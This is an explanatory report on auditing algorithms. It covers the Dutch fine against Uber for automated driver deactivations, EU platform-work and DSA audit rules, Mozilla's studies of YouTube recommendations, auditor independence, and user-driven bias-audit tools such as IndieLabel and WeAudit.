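In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for the way it had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Software tracked drivers' behaviour and ratings, and Uber automatically suspended accounts that the software flagged for suspected fraud, such as an unnecessary detour. The authority found that low ratings could also lead to suspension or permanent removal without human involvement, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The authority says Uber has since stopped the practice.

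The investigation began with drivers' complaints. Ben Ali lost access to his Uber account after organising protests in 2019, and came to believe an algorithm had made the decision. He worked with PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps workers retrieve their data. 171 French drivers took their cases to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021, while *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), a press release from PersonalData.IO, dates it to 2019. CNIL passed the case to its Dutch counterpart. The same group's complaints also led to the €10 million fine and to a €290 million fine in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States.

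The drivers' complaints started the investigation but could not have settled it. A driver could see that her account had closed without warning, and many drivers together could show that this happened often. But only Uber's internal records and staff could show whether an employee had looked at the case first, and the regulator had the power to demand that information. The British audit of pay was separate and concerned different decisions.

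Uber is appealing and calls the fine disproportionate. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, quotes the company as saying that its policies include human review and allow drivers to dispute suspensions. Uber adds that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivation. The last claim contradicts the regulator's finding about low ratings, so the appeal may depend partly on what Uber's staff actually did.

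The company also argues that few people were affected, since it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number covers only one year of four and leaves out everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud. It is still relevant to the size of the fine, because the authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover. The fine is about 1.85 per cent of turnover, and the law allows up to 4 per cent. PPC Land cites an analysis which found that companies had overturned or were still challenging close to 40 per cent of all GDPR fines by value, so Uber may pay less or nothing.

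In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make clear that a company may leave some decisions entirely to software even where a human could have made them. According to PPC Land, the case against Uber would have been different under that text.

### The claim over dynamic pay

The fine did not compensate drivers or concern their pay. In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange International, an organisation linked to the audit's partner, filed a collective claim over dynamic pay at the Amsterdam District Court. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the claim covers drivers in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania. *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026) puts their number at about 241,000.

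The claimants argue that setting pay and allocating jobs by algorithm are automated decisions with serious effects on drivers, and that Uber has breached Article 22. They also object to Uber's use of drivers' data to train its models and to its transfers of data outside the EU. They want compensation and an order to stop the harm. Uber denies the allegations.

The consultancy Oxera estimated that dynamic pay had cost affected UK drivers an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, or £3.44 an hour in real terms. It put the loss for Dutch drivers at €7,500 a year since 2022. The UK hourly figure is close to the £3.14 fall in the Oxford audit, but the two cover different periods, and Oxera was working for the claimants.

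To win compensation for lost pay, the claimants will have to show that Uber's unlawful conduct caused the loss. The Oxford audit could not establish this, since pay might also have fallen because Uber had more drivers. A court can order Uber to produce evidence about how the model sets pay, which drivers cannot obtain through subject access requests alone. Innsworth Capital is funding the claim. According to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, its fee could take up to 25 per cent of a driver's compensation if the claimants cannot get Uber to pay it.

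PersonalData.IO is preparing a separate suit to seek compensation for drivers after the August fine.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024, partly so that workers would not need requests and lawsuits to get this kind of information. It requires platforms to tell workers which decisions they automate or support with software, what kinds of data they use, and what the main parameters are and how much each one counts. Platforms must give the same information to workers' representatives and, on request, to national authorities. Workers can also take their data, including ratings, with them.

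A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons for it, and workers can ask for an explanation of other decisions that software made or supported, including those about pay. If a worker requests a review, the platform normally has two weeks to reply. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated systems affect workers, and must involve workers' representatives.

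The directive would combine an institutional audit with some of the access that drivers have had to fight for. Disclosing the parameters behind pay would help representatives decide what to test, and collective access to information would address the complaint that data rights belong only to individuals. But the directive does not give every driver the full trip records that the Oxford audit relied on, so an independent check would still require subject access requests.

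Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until a country does so, drivers there generally cannot enforce it against a private company such as Uber. The directive does not apply in the UK, so the drivers whose records the Oxford audit used cannot rely on it.

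## YouTube recommendations: volunteers' viewing records and audits under EU law

YouTube viewers can record recommendations as they appear on screen, whereas Uber drivers had to request their records from the company. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, twice recruited tens of thousands of viewers to collect such data. In the first study, volunteers reported which videos they regretted watching. In the second, Mozilla tested whether YouTube's feedback buttons work. Since 2023, EU law has also required YouTube to undergo a yearly independent audit. The volunteers' data showed that the buttons prevented fewer than half of unwanted recommendations, while the auditor concluded that YouTube's controls met the legal requirements.

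### Reports of regretted videos

For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), volunteers installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter. When they regretted watching a video, they could click an icon and fill in a form. The extension sent Mozilla the video's details and recorded whether the volunteer had reached it through a recommendation, a search or another route. Volunteers could also send up to five YouTube pages they had visited beforehand. The extension counted all the videos they watched, without recording which ones, so that Mozilla could calculate how often people regretted what they saw.

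Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people took part, but only 1,662 of them sent reports, 3,362 in total. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined, and the reported videos ranged from conspiracy theories about Covid-19 to a sexualised parody of *Toy Story*.

Mozilla concluded that "the algorithm is the problem", partly because 71 per cent of the reports concerned recommended videos. That share means little without a figure for how much of the volunteers' viewing came from recommendations. Mozilla also cites a YouTube executive's 2018 statement that recommendations drive at least 70 per cent of viewing time. If the same was true of the volunteers, most of the reports would have concerned recommended videos even if people regretted them no more often than other videos.

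Volunteers reported regretting 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. But people who search have already chosen a subject, so they would probably have fewer regrets even if YouTube chose its recommendations well.

People who install an extension for reporting regrets may be unusually critical of YouTube, so these rates do not apply to viewers in general. The comparison between recommendations and searches is sounder because the same volunteers supplied both figures, though it could still be biased if people who blamed the algorithm were more willing to report recommended videos than ones they had searched for. Self-selection is a bigger problem for Mozilla's comparison of countries, which found 17.5 regrets per 10,000 videos where English is not the main language and 11.0 where it is, because volunteers in Brazil, for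 example, may differ from those in the United States in ways unrelated to YouTube.

Research assistants at the University of Exeter reviewed about a third of the volunteers' reports and estimated that 12.2 per cent of reported videos should not have been on YouTube, or should not have been recommended, under the company's guidelines. If that share holds for recommended videos, volunteers reported fewer than 2 such videos per 10,000 they watched. YouTube estimated that about 17 of every 10,000 views were of videos that broke its rules. Unless the volunteers saw far fewer of these videos than other people did, they did not report most of the ones they saw.

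### A randomised test of the buttons

The second study, Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, relied on volunteers rejecting videos rather than reporting bad ones. A new version of the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and recommendations, which participants could click to reject a video. Mozilla randomly assigned participants to six groups. In four of them, clicking the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback for each group: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from the watch history. In the control group, clicking it sent nothing, which Mozilla compares to the placebo in a medical trial. The sixth group did not see the button, so Mozilla could test whether an easier button led people to give more feedback.

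From December 2021 to June 2022, 22,722 participants shared 567,880,195 video recommendations. Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the participant had rejected. Researchers reviewed about 40,000 pairs of videos, according to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*. Mozilla also worked with researchers from Exeter on a machine-learning model for measuring similarity between videos, according to the executive summary quoted in infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022).

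The table combines the rates of bad recommendations given by Tubefilter (2022) with Mozilla's figures for the share that each kind of feedback prevented.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Rate of bad recommendations | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 39% | |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

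Tubefilter describes the rates as percentages of participants, but Mozilla describes them as percentages of the "high-risk" pairs of videos that its assistants assessed, so they do not show that 39 per cent of anyone's recommendations were bad. The last column compares each group with the control group. For every 39 bad recommendations that would have appeared without feedback, "don't recommend channel" prevented about 17 and "dislike" about 5.

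Random assignment largely solves the problem of self-selection for these comparisons. All the participants had volunteered, but the feedback each one sent was assigned at random, so critics of YouTube should be about equally common in every group. The buttons could still work better or worse for people who would never install such an extension. Participants could also use YouTube's own buttons. If people in the control group did, their recommendations would have improved too, and the study would have underestimated the effect of feedback.

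YouTube objected to the standard. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, it said the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable defence of "don't recommend channel", which is only meant to block one channel. It is weaker for "not interested", since a viewer who clicks that presumably wants less of the same thing. In one of Mozilla's examples, a participant removed a video called "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week" from their watch history. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended that video again, along with dozens of others with similar titles.

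Mozilla also surveyed about 2,750 participants. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to do* reports that 39.3 per cent had seen no change, 23 per cent had mixed results and 27.6 per cent thought the controls worked. These answers are more mixed than Mozilla's conclusion that people feel the controls do not change their recommendations "at all". People who felt powerless may also have been keener to join the study and answer the survey, and random assignment does not correct for this.

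Mozilla was not a neutral party either. It had campaigned for more openness from YouTube since 2019, and it published the second study alongside a petition. It also disclosed that Firefox uses Google, YouTube's owner, as its default search engine in many regions. Mozilla published the code for the first study's extension and analysis, so others can check some of that work.

### Real viewers and test accounts

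Researchers can also study recommendations without volunteers by programming test accounts to pose as viewers, a design Sandvig and colleagues called a sock puppet audit. A test account watches videos the researchers have chosen and records what YouTube suggests next. If two accounts differ only in what they have watched, the researchers can attribute a lasting difference in recommendations to viewing history. But test accounts cannot show how many real people have such a history, or whether those people would click on the suggestions.

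Suppose a test account has a history of watching extremist videos, and 30 per cent of its recommendations are for more of them. If 10 of every 10,000 real viewers have such a history and get these recommendations at the same rate, and the rest get none, extremist videos make up 0.03 per cent of all recommendations. One researcher could correctly report that YouTube leads viewers of extremist videos to more of them, and another that it rarely recommends such videos overall.

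Published studies differ in a similar way. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 test accounts. As the accounts followed one recommendation after another, a growing share of the recommendations came from channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory. The share never exceeded 2.5 per cent, but more than a third of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation.

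For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues instead recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans recruited from a representative survey sample. A small group of people who already scored high on racial and gender resentment accounted for most views of extremist channels. They often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other websites, while people who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels. This sample represents the public better than Mozilla's volunteers do, although participants still had to agree to have their browsing recorded.

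Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Each test account first replayed a real person's viewing history. Some accounts then watched the videos that person chose next, while others only followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan content, and the difference was largest for people who had watched a lot of partisan content. This is good evidence that once people have a viewing history, their choices matter more than the algorithm. It is weaker evidence about how they acquired their tastes, since earlier recommendations may have influenced the histories that the accounts copied.

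Mozilla's first study cannot settle this dispute, because a video that somebody regrets watching is not necessarily extreme. Its second study shows that researchers can run a controlled experiment without test accounts if enough real viewers agree to use a button whose function is randomly assigned.

### The yearly audit under EU law

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly audit of platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company chooses and pays its auditor, as employers do in New York, but the fee may not depend on the result. The same firm may not do the audit for more than ten years in a row, and it may not have sold the company, during the previous year, other services related to the matters under audit.

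The company must let the auditor see all relevant data, visit its premises and get answers to questions. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor also recommends changes and a timetable. The company must then publish a response explaining what it will do about the recommendations.

The overall opinion is harder to interpret because, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) points out, one negative opinion makes it negative. In 2025 the accounting firm EY found that Google's five audited services had complied with 331 of 352 obligations, or 94 per cent, but all five got a negative overall opinion. YouTube's failures included not publishing its terms in every official EU language and responding late to some reports of illegal content. Google's complaint is fair, because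 readers can't learn anything about recommendations from a negative overall opinion.

### What YouTube's auditor tested

Two articles of the DSA deal directly with recommendations. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind them and, if viewers can choose between several options, to make the choice easily accessible. Article 38 requires large platforms to offer at least one option that does not use profiling, which is the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests.

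EY gave positive opinions on both in its *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), which covers August 2023 to May 2024. EY had much better access than Mozilla. It questioned managers and inspected code, internal documents and the dashboards staff use to monitor the recommendation system. It could therefore check YouTube's public explanation, which lists factors such as watch history, likes and dislikes, and "not interested" clicks, against a recommendation system's code and documents. EY found that they matched, which volunteers could not have established.

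EY also compared recommendations before and after changing the settings. It concluded that viewers' choices "influence the main parameters of the recommender system" and are reflected in the results. EY tested whether the settings had an effect, which is an easier test to pass than Mozilla's, which measured how many unwanted recommendations each kind of feedback prevented. Both findings can be true, because a button that prevents 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations does have an effect. Mozilla acknowledged that the controls influence recommendations but called the effect "meager".

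EY published no figure for the size of the effect, and its account of the test omits the number of accounts or videos compared. Its threshold for compliance required a control to work for at least 95 per cent of the period, with errors of no more than 5 per cent. This threshold applies to YouTube's compliance with the law as the company interpreted it, and does not limit how many unwanted videos may get through. EY also stated that it gave no assurance about the design or operation of the algorithms themselves. These limits are consistent with Solarova and colleagues' finding that early audit reports lacked technical depth, including in their treatment of recommendation systems.

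YouTube's management was responsible for interpreting the law and setting benchmarks, including the meaning of "main parameters", so the company's own definitions affect the audit's result. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce serious risks to society, but YouTube had not finished validating any of the improvements it had planned after its first risk assessment. EY therefore could not test whether they were effective. It considered that part of the requirement not yet applicable and gave a positive opinion, which the table of opinions lists without this explanation.

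Google appointed EY again for the 2025 audit. Google's response lists no advice from EY about YouTube's recommendation settings, apparently because EY again had no objection to them. The only advice it lists about recommendations is that Google should state explicitly that Google Maps takes into account how recent a post is.

EY followed the steps for changing the settings and found them "directly and easily accessible". EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, has since challenged this conclusion in a complaint against YouTube, which argues that the option without profiling is counter-intuitive and difficult to reach. An earlier usability review for Mozilla also criticised the controls and found that some pages to which YouTube directed people did nothing. Researchers could test how accessible the option is without access to YouTube's code, by asking a random sample of viewers to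 turn off profiling and counting how many succeed.

EU law requires the audit report to be published, but EY states that only Google, the European Commission and the responsible national regulator should use it.

### Whether a client's auditor can be independent

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one whose findings it dislikes. X, formerly Twitter, may have done so. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than other firms, including on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO. Other auditors could reasonably conclude that X was punishing FTI, although the timing does not prove it.

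KPMG (2026) calculated that the share of positive audit opinions across all the platforms rose from 72 to 79 per cent between the first and second years, while the share of negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. Platforms may have corrected their faults, as Google says it did in many cases. Auditors may also have become more lenient, or platforms may have chosen more lenient auditors.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter how auditors are paid. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund.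 They also had other technicians repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the repeated measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate readings.

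The experiment shows that auditors who depend on their clients can produce seriously misleading results, and that changing this arrangement can improve both the audits and the companies' behaviour. Because the researchers introduced several changes together, it does not show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeated measurements or the new pay. It also does not show that EY or any other DSA auditor has misreported. A large accounting firm has a reputation to lose, and the Commission can investigate platforms itself.

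In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) apply evidence from financial, environmental and health regulation to algorithm audits. They conclude that requiring audits will not by itself make companies accountable, because the results depend on who selects the auditors, what they are allowed to see and what happens after the audit. Their proposals include a body to oversee and accredit auditors, legally protected access for outsiders, and a national system for reporting harmful incidents to help decide what to audit.

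The EU could adopt the Gujarat arrangement fairly easily. Large platforms already pay the Commission a yearly fee for supervision, so the Commission could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors. Repeating the auditors' work would be harder. A second technician can measure the same chimney, but EY found that Google's risk assessments contained too little information for someone else to reproduce the ratings. In 2024 and again in 2025, EY recommended correcting this. Google says it improved the documentation for its 2025 assessments.

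### Researchers' access and the legal risks of data donation

Since October 29, 2025, Article 40 of the DSA has allowed researchers to apply for platform data that are not public. A national regulator, Ireland's in the case of YouTube, decides whether the applicants are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and need them to study serious risks to society in the EU. If it approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. Under the Commission's rules, researchers may request, for example, the results of a platform's own experiments. If YouTube has tested how well its buttons work for ordinary viewers, those results could provide evidence without the self-selection in Mozilla's study.

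A separate provision requires platforms to give qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access without undue delay to data that anyone can see, such as public posts and view counts. YouTube told EY that this usually takes 15 to 30 days. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access, including through terms that forbade researchers to collect public data themselves. But YouTube's recommendations to logged-in users are not public, so a study like Mozilla's still requires either an approved application or volunteers.

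Recruiting volunteers carries legal risks. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, asked Instagram users to install a browser extension that recorded which posts appeared in their feeds. About 1,500 people did so, and the results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. In May 2021 Facebook, which owned Instagram, told AlgorithmWatch that the project breached its terms of service and might violate data protection law, because the feeds contained posts by people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action and ended the project that July. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

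The dispute over New York University's Ad Observatory was similar. Volunteers used an extension to share the political advertisements they saw on Facebook and information about how advertisers had targeted them. Facebook demanded that the researchers stop in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, and disabled their accounts in August 2021. It cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Sam Levine replied for the FTC that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

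Neither dispute produced a court ruling on whether data donation of this kind is lawful. Facebook's privacy argument has some merit, because a volunteer's feed contains posts by other people, for whom the volunteer can't consent. Mozilla reduced this problem in its first study by recording only the number of videos people watched, unless they chose to report a video. But a company that may be at fault has an interest in invoking other people's privacy. A small organisation may give up a lawful project because it can't afford to defend it, as AlgorithmWatch's retreat suggests.

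## IndieLabel and WeAudit: experiments with audit tools for ordinary users

In Mozilla's studies of YouTube, volunteers supplied the data while researchers chose the questions and did the analysis. Other researchers have built tools that let users do more of this themselves, from choosing what to test to writing a report for the developer. IndieLabel helps people audit software that detects toxic comments, and WeAudit helps them audit software that generates images from text. Both tools address difficulties people have when searching for harmful behaviour unaided.

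### How people search on their own

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues asked 23 people to look for harmful bias in systems they used. The researchers recruited participants through social media, job advertisements and community mailing lists, and tried to include people from many backgrounds.

Each participant first spent about an hour on a video call, searching Google Images and thinking aloud. The researchers had chosen five subjects for which they expected biased results: a librarian, a thug, one person nagging another, a beautiful woman and a wedding. Searches for "thug" mostly returned pictures of Black men. Participants then made up their own searches. Over the next 14 days, they kept a diary of possible cases of bias they found online, with a screenshot and a note on whom each one might harm. Finally, groups of three to five people discussed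 some of these reports in four workshops.

Participants usually noticed the biases the researchers had expected, and often others. For example, the researchers knew that the pictures of weddings lacked same-sex couples, but many participants also pointed out the absence of disabled people.

People's own lives heavily influenced what they looked for. A plus-size participant noticed the narrow range of body sizes in pictures of a "group of people". A participant in a lesbian relationship, tired of pictures of straight weddings, searched directly for "lesbian wedding". During a workshop discussion of why "person with disability" mostly returned pictures of wheelchairs and canes, a participant recalled searching online for the symptoms of an autistic child in the family and getting misleading results. An auditor without these experiences might never have tried the same searches or seen why the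 results mattered.

Fourteen participants tested their suspicions by making comparisons. One searched for "good neighborhood", then for "bad neighborhood", and compared the pictures. This is a simple black-box test, and Google Images makes it easy because it displays many results side by side. DeVos and colleagues acknowledge that patterns may be harder to see in other systems.

In the diaries, 22 people submitted 160 reports, 74 from everyday internet use and 86 from deliberate searching. The researchers call them all "evidence-supported", but only 84 contained any sign that an algorithm was responsible, 126 explained why the behaviour was harmful, and 77 did both. The other 83 lacked one or both of these, but they were not failures, because the researchers had encouraged people to send in cases they were unsure about. Still, a company that received all 160 would have to work out which ones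 concerned its software.

### Where their judgment was less reliable

Experience could also stop people from noticing a bias. One participant did not object to the makeup in pictures of beautiful women because their mother had taught them that women should wear it. Another thought the results of the same search represented every race, while many others complained that the pictures lacked racial diversity. Google may not have shown everyone the same pictures, but the participants also disagreed about how much diversity was enough. When they found only one or two pictures of a certain type of person, some considered the results biased, while others thought those pictures were enough to make the results fair.

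Some participants expected a bias, ran a search and declared the bias confirmed with little or no evidence. DeVos and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs, and recommend that audit tools guard against it.

People also applied different standards. Suppose 30 per cent of workers in some occupation are women, and 8 of the first 40 pictures show women. Someone who thinks the pictures should match the workforce would expect 12 women and find 4 missing, while someone who wants equal numbers of women and men would expect 20 and find 12 missing. A third person might assume the pictures are accurate and conclude that few women do the job. Seven participants reasoned this way, which is a serious weakness in an auditor because it treats the output being audited as evidence of what the output should be.

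Ten participants said it was hard to know whether a bias was real. One workshop discussed a person who had searched YouTube for beginners' lessons in game design and kept getting recommendations for videos featuring or aimed at men. The group said it would need details such as the viewer's age, gender and earlier searches to tell whether YouTube favoured men in general or had adapted to one viewer. Wu and Xian (2024), in *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems*, identify related obstacles: users know little about algorithms, have no structured way to test them and get noisy results. They propose a tool, MapMyFeed, that would guide people with prompts.

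The 23 participants were not a cross-section of users either. No volunteers described themselves as very conservative, and twice as many women as men took part, even though the researchers had invited every man who filled in the questionnaire. DeVos and colleagues think the topic may have appealed more to people affected by bias. Such a group may be useful for finding problems, but it could overlook biases that mainly bother other people.

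### How IndieLabel works

Lam, Gordon and colleagues designed IndieLabel, presented in *End-User Audits* (2022), so that people without technical training could examine a whole system instead of a few results. They tested it on Perspective API, a widely used classifier that scores text for toxicity. Publishers such as the *New York Times* and *El País* have used Perspective API to label comments, reject them automatically or send them to a human moderator.

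To find patterns in a classifier's mistakes, an auditor would normally have to read and rate thousands of comments. With IndieLabel, the auditor rates about 20, and the tool predicts how they would rate others. It uses the individual ratings that many people gave to comments to train the classifier, and bases its predictions on the raters who tend to agree with the auditor. Online shops use this technique, called collaborative filtering, to recommend products that similar customers bought.

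Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how a user carries out an audit. The user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with more near the boundary between toxic and non-toxic, where opinions are hardest to predict. The tool takes about 30 seconds to learn from these ratings. The user then picks a topic from a list or creates one, and sees a chart of where the classifier agrees and disagrees with the user's predicted opinions. They can read the comments behind the chart, select some as evidence and write a report explaining what the classifier gets wrong. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

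A simplified, invented example shows how the prediction works. Ratings run from 0 to 4, and a comment counts as toxic if it scores 2 or more. A user, Nora, gives three comments scores of 4, 0 and 1. An earlier rater, Alex, gave them the same scores, while another, Ben, gave all three a 3. In a fourth comment, which Nora has not seen, a gay man describes himself with a word that other people use as a slur. Alex gave it 0 and Ben gave it 4. Because only Alex's earlier scores match Nora's, the tool might give Alex's score nine times as much weight as Ben's and predict a score of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for Nora. If the classifier scores the comment at 3, the tool records a disagreement.

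The tool repeats this for every comment on the topic. Suppose 200 comments contain the word.

| | Tool predicts Nora would find it toxic | Tool predicts she would not |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier calls it toxic | 25 | 95 |
| Classifier does not | 5 | 75 |

The classifier appears to flag 95 comments that Nora would allow and to miss 5 that she would object to. She hypothesizes that it cannot distinguish gay people's descriptions of themselves from insults. She reads some of the 95 comments to check whether they are such descriptions, selects the clearest examples and writes her report.

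### Disagreements that the tool creates

Nora has rated only 20 comments, so nearly all of her opinions in the table are predictions. If the tool guessed wrong for one comment in five, at random, it would show 40 disagreements even if Nora agreed with the classifier about all 200 comments. The classifier flagged 120 comments, so 24 of those would appear wrongly flagged, and 16 of the other 80 would appear wrongly left unflagged. Random error at this rate could not account for the 95 in Nora's table, but a topic with 24 apparent mistakes might have no real ones.

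She can check the predictions by reading a random selection of the comments. If she reads 20 of the 95 and would allow 16, she can reasonably estimate that the classifier wrongly flagged about 76 by her standards, though the true number probably lies between 60 and 90. The selection has to be random because the most striking examples, which make the best evidence in a report, are a poor basis for estimating the rest.

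Systematic errors are harder to detect. Suppose very few of the earlier raters were gay, and most of the others scored the word as toxic wherever it appeared. The tool would then have few people like Alex to learn from and might predict that Nora finds the comments toxic too. Her chart would show agreement, so she would have no reason to look further. IndieLabel could therefore work worst for people whose views were rare among the original raters, although these people may have the most to add. Nora could reduce the problem by rating more comments that contain the word.

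*ORES Inspect* presents a tool for auditing a model that classifies Wikipedia edits as damaging or not. The auditor chooses a subset of pages, edits or editors, inspects a sample and labels each edit by hand, so the tool doesn't need to predict the auditor's judgements. If an auditor labels 50 edits that the model called damaging and finds 30 of them harmless, the model's error rate for such edits is about 60 per cent, give or take 14 percentage points. This takes more work than rating 20 comments, and the auditor must decide in advance where to look. Auditors are therefore better off using IndieLabel to find a hypothesis and direct labelling to test it.

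### What the participants found

Lam and colleagues recruited 17 people without technical backgrounds to audit Perspective API. Working independently of one another, the participants found problems that experts had already documented. They also raised problems that had received less attention, reporting that the classifier missed veiled forms of hate that perpetuate stigma and wrongly flagged slurs that marginalized communities have reclaimed, as in Nora's example.

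Some of these findings were newer than others. Stanford HAI's article lists the flagging of comments about sensitive topics such as race among the problems experts had not known about. But Lam, Pan and colleagues report in *Anyone Can Audit!* that earlier research had already found that Perspective API gave higher toxicity scores to text that mentioned racial or gender identities or used phrases associated with African American English. The participants' objection to how comments about race were treated looks much like a rediscovery. Veiled hate is a better example of what users can add, because a test that searches for offensive words would miss a comment that contains none.

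Participants sometimes disagreed about the rule the classifier should follow, which better evidence about the classifier would not settle. Some thought a slur for people with intellectual disabilities was toxic only when used as an insult, while others thought it had no place in their community at all.

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues found the same problem on a much larger scale in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, which surveyed 17,280 people. Groups historically at risk of harassment, such as LGBTQ+ people and young adults, were more likely to call a random comment toxic, as were people who had experienced harassment themselves. A classifier that perfectly matches average opinion will therefore still miss some comments that these groups find toxic. IndieLabel makes such differences visible by using each auditor's opinion as the standard. But the developer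 still has to decide whose opinion the classifier should follow, and cannot treat 17 reports as a vote on that question.

Michelle Lam, who led the project, wants platforms to invite users to audit systems before release, when developers can still change them easily. Meanwhile, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit, has put a version of IndieLabel online and lets people submit their reports to its public database of AI flaws. Publishing the reports preserves the evidence, but developers don't have to respond. Lam acknowledges that users who work without a company's cooperation have to rely on public pressure.

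### WeAudit and what makes a report usable

IndieLabel works with a fixed collection of comments, but image generators have no such collection because users can type anything and get a new picture each time. WeAudit was designed for image generators, with advice from users and AI developers at companies.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes how WeAudit organizes an audit into two overlapping loops, "investigate" and "deliberate". Together they contain six activities: exploring possible problems, inspecting what the program produces, reflecting on whether it is harmful, reporting it, discussing it with others and verifying it. A user might ask for pictures of a nurse on a children's ward, notice that they all show women, and ask for pictures of a surgeon to compare. After the user reports the pattern, someone else might suggest repeating the request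 without mentioning the children's ward, so the discussion leads back to a new test.

Users can see worked examples and what other people have tried, and discuss their findings. This addresses a weakness of the diary study by DeVos and colleagues, in which participants worked alone and often lacked the information needed to interpret a result. It also supports the mutual checking that some Twitter users improvised when they tested each other's theories about photo cropping.

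Park and colleagues report that, in a study lasting several weeks, WeAudit's users found subtle failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. People who work on AI at companies considered the users' reports actionable and were interested in using them in their own evaluations. Park's team includes some of WeAudit's developers, so this assessment is not independent. The researchers also evaluated WeAudit as a whole, so they could not determine whether the examples, the discussions or the report form improved the results most. The professionals' favorable opinions in interviews also do not show that they would act on the reports.

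The workshops run by DeVos and colleagues give a more concrete idea of what a usable report contains. Participants filled in a template with who should receive the report, what had happened, what evidence they had, what evidence was still missing and what should happen next. Listing the missing evidence is particularly valuable because it helps the developer decide what to test next. If a user writes "all 12 pictures showed women, but I tried only one wording" instead of "every picture showed a woman", the developer knows how many pictures there were and that other wordings still need testing.

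Park and colleagues note that auditors sometimes leave out valid findings because writing them up is tedious, and that audit reports vary a lot in structure and detail. This variation makes it hard to combine reports from many users.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

Park and colleagues tested whether AI could do some of this work. They spent four months consulting three practitioners who had audited AI for online shopping, then assigned each task to a person, an AI model or both.

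| Task | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Proposes messages to send to the system | Choose, edit or discard them |
| Inspect | Nothing | Read the replies and decide what to try next |
| Reflect | Flags possible failures | Confirm or dismiss them |
| Report | Writes a draft | Correct and submit it |
| Combine reports | Groups findings from many audits | Nothing |
| Review | Nothing | Company staff decide which findings matter |

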